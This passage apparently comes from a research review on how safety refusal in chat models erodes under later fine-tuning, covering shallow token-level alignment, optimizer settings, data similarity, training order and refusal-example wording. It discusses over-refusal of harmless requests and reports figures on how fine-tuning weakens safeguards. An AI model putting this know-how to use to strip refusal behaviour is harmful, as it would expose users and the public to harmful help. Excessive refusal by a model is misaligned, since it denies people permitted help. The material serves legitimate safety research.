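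After fine-tuning on such data, the model was bad at counting a's, but removing 5 to 15 neurons brought that ability back and weakened the new one. A simple probe could often still read the number of a's from the activations. Retraining the model to count a's took about 3,000 steps in the hardest case, and 100 to 1,000 when it had practiced counting b's more during pretraining. A comparison model that had never learned to count a's needed about 4,500 steps.

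Jain and colleagues found something similar in models that write short children's stories. They trained one model to stop writing plot twists and compared it with a model that had never seen any. Both wrote twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of training on twists, the first model wrote them in 56% of its stories and the second in 31%. After 300 steps, the rates were 69% and 44%. The first model learned faster, apparently because it had kept much of its earlier ability to write twists.

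*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* extends the idea to safety training, again with synthetic data. It reports that three common methods change the feed-forward weights only minimally.

Jain and colleagues warn that unrelated fine-tuning could accidentally remove a safety wrapper. This is plausible, but their experiments restored a hidden ability by training on that same ability, not on unrelated data. That is closer to training a chat model on harmful answers than to training it on recipes.

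The wrapper account also suggests that later fine-tuning is itself a wrapper, with refusal largely intact beneath it. That would explain why a few safety examples restore refusal so quickly. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models keep the shape of their loss landscape for harmful content, and suggests that fine-tuning moves safety behavior to less influential parts of the weights without erasing it.

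How thin the wrapper is depends partly on training. Fine-tuning with a larger learning rate, which makes each update bigger, changed the small models more deeply, and in some cases the probe recovered the old count less accurately.

### Safety training a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues propose that safety training is thin in another sense, because it mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. They took harmful answers to the HEx-PHI requests and measured, at each token, how differently the chat model and its base model would continue:

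difference at token k = KL(chat model's prediction, base model's prediction)

Both models are given the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. In Llama and Gemma, the difference between their predictions for the next token was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

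The researchers attribute this to how developers train models to refuse. People who write example replies rarely start giving harmful help and then stop, so the model sees few examples of changing course. In reinforcement learning, a model that refuses immediately almost never begins a harmful answer, so there is nothing to penalize. Neither method teaches the model to refuse after it has started a harmful answer. Learning a skill that changes how replies begin could therefore weaken refusal substantially, which fits the earlier result that protecting the opening tokens prevented most of the harm from training on lists and poems.

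Changing the training method can change which tokens safety training affects. When Qi and colleagues added examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, safety training also affected later tokens, and the model withstood several kinds of attack better. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request and state a decision before it replies. With this method, the effect of training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also trace the concentration on early tokens to the dynamics of safety training.

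Measuring refusal token by token probably makes it look shallower than it is. Any model's choice to answer or refuse will show in its first words, however much processing produced it. Once a harmful answer is well under way, its next words are also easier to predict, so two models will tend to agree on them. The failure to stop partway through a harmful answer is a real weakness, but the signal behind a refusal can still build up over many layers of the network even when it mainly affects the first words of the reply.

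### Optimization settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) most directly challenge the idea of an inevitable loss in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, varying the learning rate, the number of examples per update and the number of passes through the data. They measured usefulness with MT-Bench, in which a model scores answers from 1 to 10. The best settings lowered harmful compliance from 15.96% to 4.62% at similar usefulness.

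To test whether smaller updates protect refusal only because the model learns less, the researchers trained models with these updates for longer. The extra training did not cancel the benefit. At one lower learning rate, it reduced harmful compliance from 15.56% to 8.56%, while usefulness stayed the same or improved. The researchers suggest that large, noisy updates push a model out of a region of weights where it remains safe.

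They also kept a running average of the weights during training:

new average = η × old average + (1 − η) × current weights

The averaged weights start at the original model's values and change slowly during training. With η at 0.9, when a weight jumps from 1 to 2, its average rises only to 1.1. Using the averaged model reduced harmful compliance to about 2.7% without any safety examples.

The choice of data made an even larger difference:

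| Training data | Examples | Usefulness (1 to 10) | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 14,400 | 3.88 | 15.96% |
| Alpaca | 49,800 | 4.98 | 18.46% |
| Orca | 15,000 | 4.83 | 0.0% |
| Orca | 50,000 | 5.04 | 0.19% |

The model trained on 50,000 Orca examples was the most useful of the four and lost almost none of its refusal behavior. This comes close to refuting the strongest claim, although the test did not cover over-refusal. Orca may also protect refusal, unlike the other datasets. Its answers came from a safety-trained assistant and may carry some of that assistant's caution, much as mentions of being an AI seemed to protect Llama in the experiment with questions about Singapore.

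The figures come from keyword matching, which misses harmful help that follows a stock refusal phrase. Even the best settings didn't eliminate the loss on Dolly. Other researchers found almost no harmful answers from the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the remaining 2.7% to 4.6% probably includes some real damage. A weak tendency in current networks could account for that remainder, but most of the original 16% depended on the settings.

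### Similarity between safety data and later data

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* examines the original safety training as a possible cause of the collapse. It hypothesizes that refusal is more fragile when the safety examples resemble the later fine-tuning data.

Companies rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers built their own chat models from Llama 2 base models. They used 52,000 ordinary conversations and up to 7,774 harmful prompts with replies from Meta's chat model. For each later task, they selected the 5,000 safety examples whose activations were most similar to the task data, the 5,000 least similar, or a random 5,000. The table gives the share of harmful replies on HEx-PHI:

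| Model and later training | Most similar | Random | Least similar | All 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before later training | 7.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 32.3% |
| 7B, dialogue summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% | 29.7% |
| 13B, before later training | 16.7% | 11.3% | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| 13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% | 38.0% |
| 13B, dialogue summaries | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% | 53.3% |

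Among the three selections of 5,000, the least similar examples gave the best result in all four comparisons after harmless training. The largest difference was 10.3 points, but fragility explains only part of it, because the 13-billion-parameter models trained on similar examples were already 6.3 points worse on average before the later training. The least similar examples did worst in one further test, in which the 7-billion-parameter model was then trained on openly harmful examples. The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity, since using all 7,774 examples lowered the harmful rate by 6 to 17 points compared with the least similar 5,000.

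Kim and colleagues' data show the opposite pattern. Of their three datasets, Orca was the most similar to a set of safety data, yet it did the least damage. But its similarity score was only 0.013, and they doubt that such small values can explain the result. The two studies also measured similarity differently, one by comparing whole datasets and the other by comparing individual examples. Similarity may affect how long refusal lasts, but the size and direction of the effect seem too unreliable to predict what a new dataset will do.

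### The order of training

Safety training usually comes before any fine-tuning by customers, so refusal could be forgotten simply because it was learned first. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training the Llama 2 7B base model on pairs of tasks in both orders. Each pair combined science or commonsense questions with one of three safety tasks: labeling statements as toxic, answering questions designed to expose social bias, or responding to criticism after an unsafe remark. Each dataset had 2,261 examples.

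Averaged over the nine pairs, accuracy on the safety task fell by 17.9 points when the ordinary task came second. Accuracy on the ordinary task fell by only 3.8 points when the safety task came second. The researchers relate this to the curvature of the loss after the first task:

rise in loss ≤ ½ × ρ × (distance moved)²

where ρ is the curvature in the steepest direction, much like the sharpness in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Two of the three safety tasks ended in sharply curved regions. Across all six tasks, curvature explained 85% of the variation in forgetting, though six tasks are few for such a calculation.

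This looks like evidence that current networks lose safety more easily than other skills, but none of the tasks tested refusal. The format of the answers may explain much of the forgetting. After the model was trained on yes/no commonsense questions, its accuracy at labeling toxic statements fell to 53.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both tasks require a choice between two answers, so learning the commonsense task may have overwritten the toxicity task. The free-form dialogue task, which most resembles refusal, never lost more than 4.4 points.

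Putting safety training last is not a complete solution either. The order of training can also change over-refusal. Son and colleagues found that Llama refused far more harmless requests when it was trained to refuse harmful ones first and to admit ignorance second. And a developer who releases a model's weights can't control what others train it on afterwards. Retraining on some of the old safety data is easier to arrange. When Ung and colleagues retrained their models on 5% of the original data, performance on the safety tasks nearly returned to its earlier level.

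### How refusal examples are written

A conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness should also show up as over-refusal, which depends heavily on how the safety training examples are worded. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split typical refusals into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons that follow. They trained base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples, changing only how the safety replies were written.

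For Llama-3.1-8B, the table gives the share of requests the model answered in two harmful sets (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct) and two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (XSTest and OKTest):

| Safety replies in training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reasons | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| Statement only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% |
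| Varied statements, then reasons | 2%, 2% | 55%, 55% |
| Neutral opening, then reasons | 2%, 4% | 44%, 46% |
| Reasons only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 4%, 5% | 80%, 72% |

Removing the stock statement greatly reduced over-refusal and only slightly increased harmful compliance. Replacing it with "Thank you for asking!" reduced over-refusal much less, even though that phrase contains no refusal. The problem therefore seems to come less from refusal language than from the model learning to produce a fixed opening whenever a request contains an alarming word.

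Kim and Kim tested this by adding the statement only when a harmful training request contained a particular word. Adding it to requests with "shoot" lowered the share of harmless "shoot" requests the model answered from 88% to 72% and hardly changed the results for most other words. The effect was less specific for "money". The model answered 60% of harmless "money" requests after training on reasons alone, 36% when the statement was added to harmful requests with "money", and 42% when it was added to those with any of the other four words. With only 50 requests per word, the difference between 36% and 42% is three requests.

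These results show that much of the apparent conflict can come from 256 badly designed examples, but some of it remains. In Mistral-7B, reasons that named the requested act raised the share of harmless requests answered from 49% to 83% and from 55% to 85%, but harmful compliance also rose, from 1% to 6% and from 0% to 8%. A developer who could tolerate no increase in harmful compliance would still face a trade-off, though a much better one. The experiments measured the models right after safety training, so they don't show whether refusals without a stock opening survive later fine-tuning any better.

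### Lost refusal or lost ability

Explanations of why refusal declines are useful only if refusal has really declined. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who proposed using performance on the trained skill to decide how long to train, provide a way to check. For each model and skill, they selected the LoRA-trained version with the highest accuracy, as a developer probably would. They then tested it on 1,840 harmful requests from four public collections and had Llama Guard 3 flag harmful replies. The results for the two larger models, before and after training, were:

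| Trained skill | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Harmful replies | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 45.9% → 68.5% | 5.1% → 6.9% | 44.4% → 76.8% | 6.8% → 7.0% |
| Science with reasoning | 48.1% → 74.1% | 5.1% → 3.6% | 23.7% → 77.7% | 6.8% → 5.7% |
| Multiple-choice science | 76.4% → 85.6% | 5.1% → 6.5% | 86.4% → 91.0% | 6.8% → 35.8% |
| Yes/no reading | 72.0% → 90.8% | 5.1% → 7.8% | 87.3% → 91.3% | 6.8% → 7.1% |

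In seven of the eight cases, the rate of harmful replies changed by less than 3 points while accuracy rose, sometimes by a lot. The exception is Qwen after multiple-choice training, where the rate of harmful replies rose 29 points. Most of that rise may come from incoherent replies, which Llama Guard tends to mislabel as unsafe.

The gains in accuracy also call for some caution, because a program extracted the answers and the researchers warn that differences in format may have made some models look less accurate than they were. Part of what the models learned may have been how to present an answer. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that each gain in skill weakens refusal.

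Losing ability can also make a model look safer, as it can with StrongREJECT scores. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama on Alpaca, harmful replies became less common between the first and fifth passes through the data, even though the model complied with more requests overall. The decline could reflect responsibly worded answers or poor ones. The researchers recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to another language model, because incoherent replies tend to have high perplexity.

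Changing the test requests can also reverse the conclusion. After mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful replies than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more on requests selected for clearly harmful intent.

Choosing models by accuracy also casts doubt on some of the largest reported losses, such as Llama's after full-parameter training on 100 Alpaca examples. A developer who checked general ability would probably not keep that version. Llama's loss after LoRA training on 5,000 examples is more worrying, because the model's general ability hardly changed.

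Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested whether protecting safety reduces accuracy, using SafeLoRA, which projects some of the new weight changes onto the difference between the chat model and its base model. After mathematics training, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful replies than the ordinary LoRA version (3.2% compared with 6.9%) and lost less than a point of accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, the same comparison showed accuracy rising from 76.8% to 81.6% and harmful replies falling from 7.0% to 5.9%. On science questions, SafeLoRA made Qwen worse on both measures. These differences may partly reflect which of many trained versions happened to score best, but they would not occur if every gain in refusal required a fixed loss of ability.
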